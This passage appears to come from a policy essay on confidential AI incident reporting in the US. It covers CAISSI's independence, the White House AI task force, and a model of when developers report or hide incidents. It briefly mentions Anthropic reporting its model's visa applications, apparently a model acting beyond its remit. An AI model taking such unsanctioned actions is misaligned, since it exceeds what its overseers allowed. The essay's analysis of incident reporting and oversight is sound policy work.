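Whoever receives a confidential report can suppress it or use it against the company that sent it. Events in Washington in 2026 gave reason to worry about both.

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the government's AI testing centre within NIST, seems a natural recipient for incident reports because it has technical staff and can't punish anyone. But Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) cites two former officials who said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress started asking why. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has had no permanent leader since a director resigned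 earlier in the year, and his predecessor lasted only days.

Critics told the Associated Press they feared officials could alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the industry. Nobody in the article claims this has happened, and the account of the new reporting line comes from anonymous sources. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. But a centre that doesn't publish its own findings would find it hard to assure the public that it acts on findings from others.

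The task force raises similar doubts. Part of its purpose is to prevent overregulation, according to an October press report relayed by AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), and a body with that aim might prefer not to publicise alarming incidents. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, points out that it doesn't include CISA, the civilian agency that already works with infrastructure operators. Experts told him that this could hamper the task force's work with those operators. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that the choice of the task force's leaders shows that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy.

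A company out of favour with the government has the opposite fear. Anthropic, which had already received the Defense Department's supply chain label, told the government about its model's visa applications, and the task force responded by publicly warning the industry. The warning may have been justified, and the government did not penalise Anthropic for the report. But a company in Anthropic's position could reasonably expect harsher treatment than one with friends in the White House.

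Suppose a favoured developer sees a 10 percent chance that a report would lead to withdrawal, and a disfavoured one sees a 50 percent chance. For the $20 billion family, the favoured developer's threshold is 0.16 and the other's is 0.78. The same law would lead the first company to report and the second to stay silent. Officials would then have many reports from companies they liked, which they might be tempted to play down, and almost none from companies they distrusted, whose silence they would treat as suspicious.

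Sending each report to more than one recipient would make it harder to bury. A developer could file with a US agency and with Britain's AI Security Institute, or with an inspector general who answers partly to Congress. But each extra recipient adds a chance of a leak. If two recipients each carry a 2 percent risk that a report leads to withdrawal, reporting confidentially is better for the developer than hiding the incident only if a hidden incident has at least a 13 percent chance of being exposed, up from 7 percent with one recipient. A developer that distrusted one of the two governments would put the risk higher and might report to neither.
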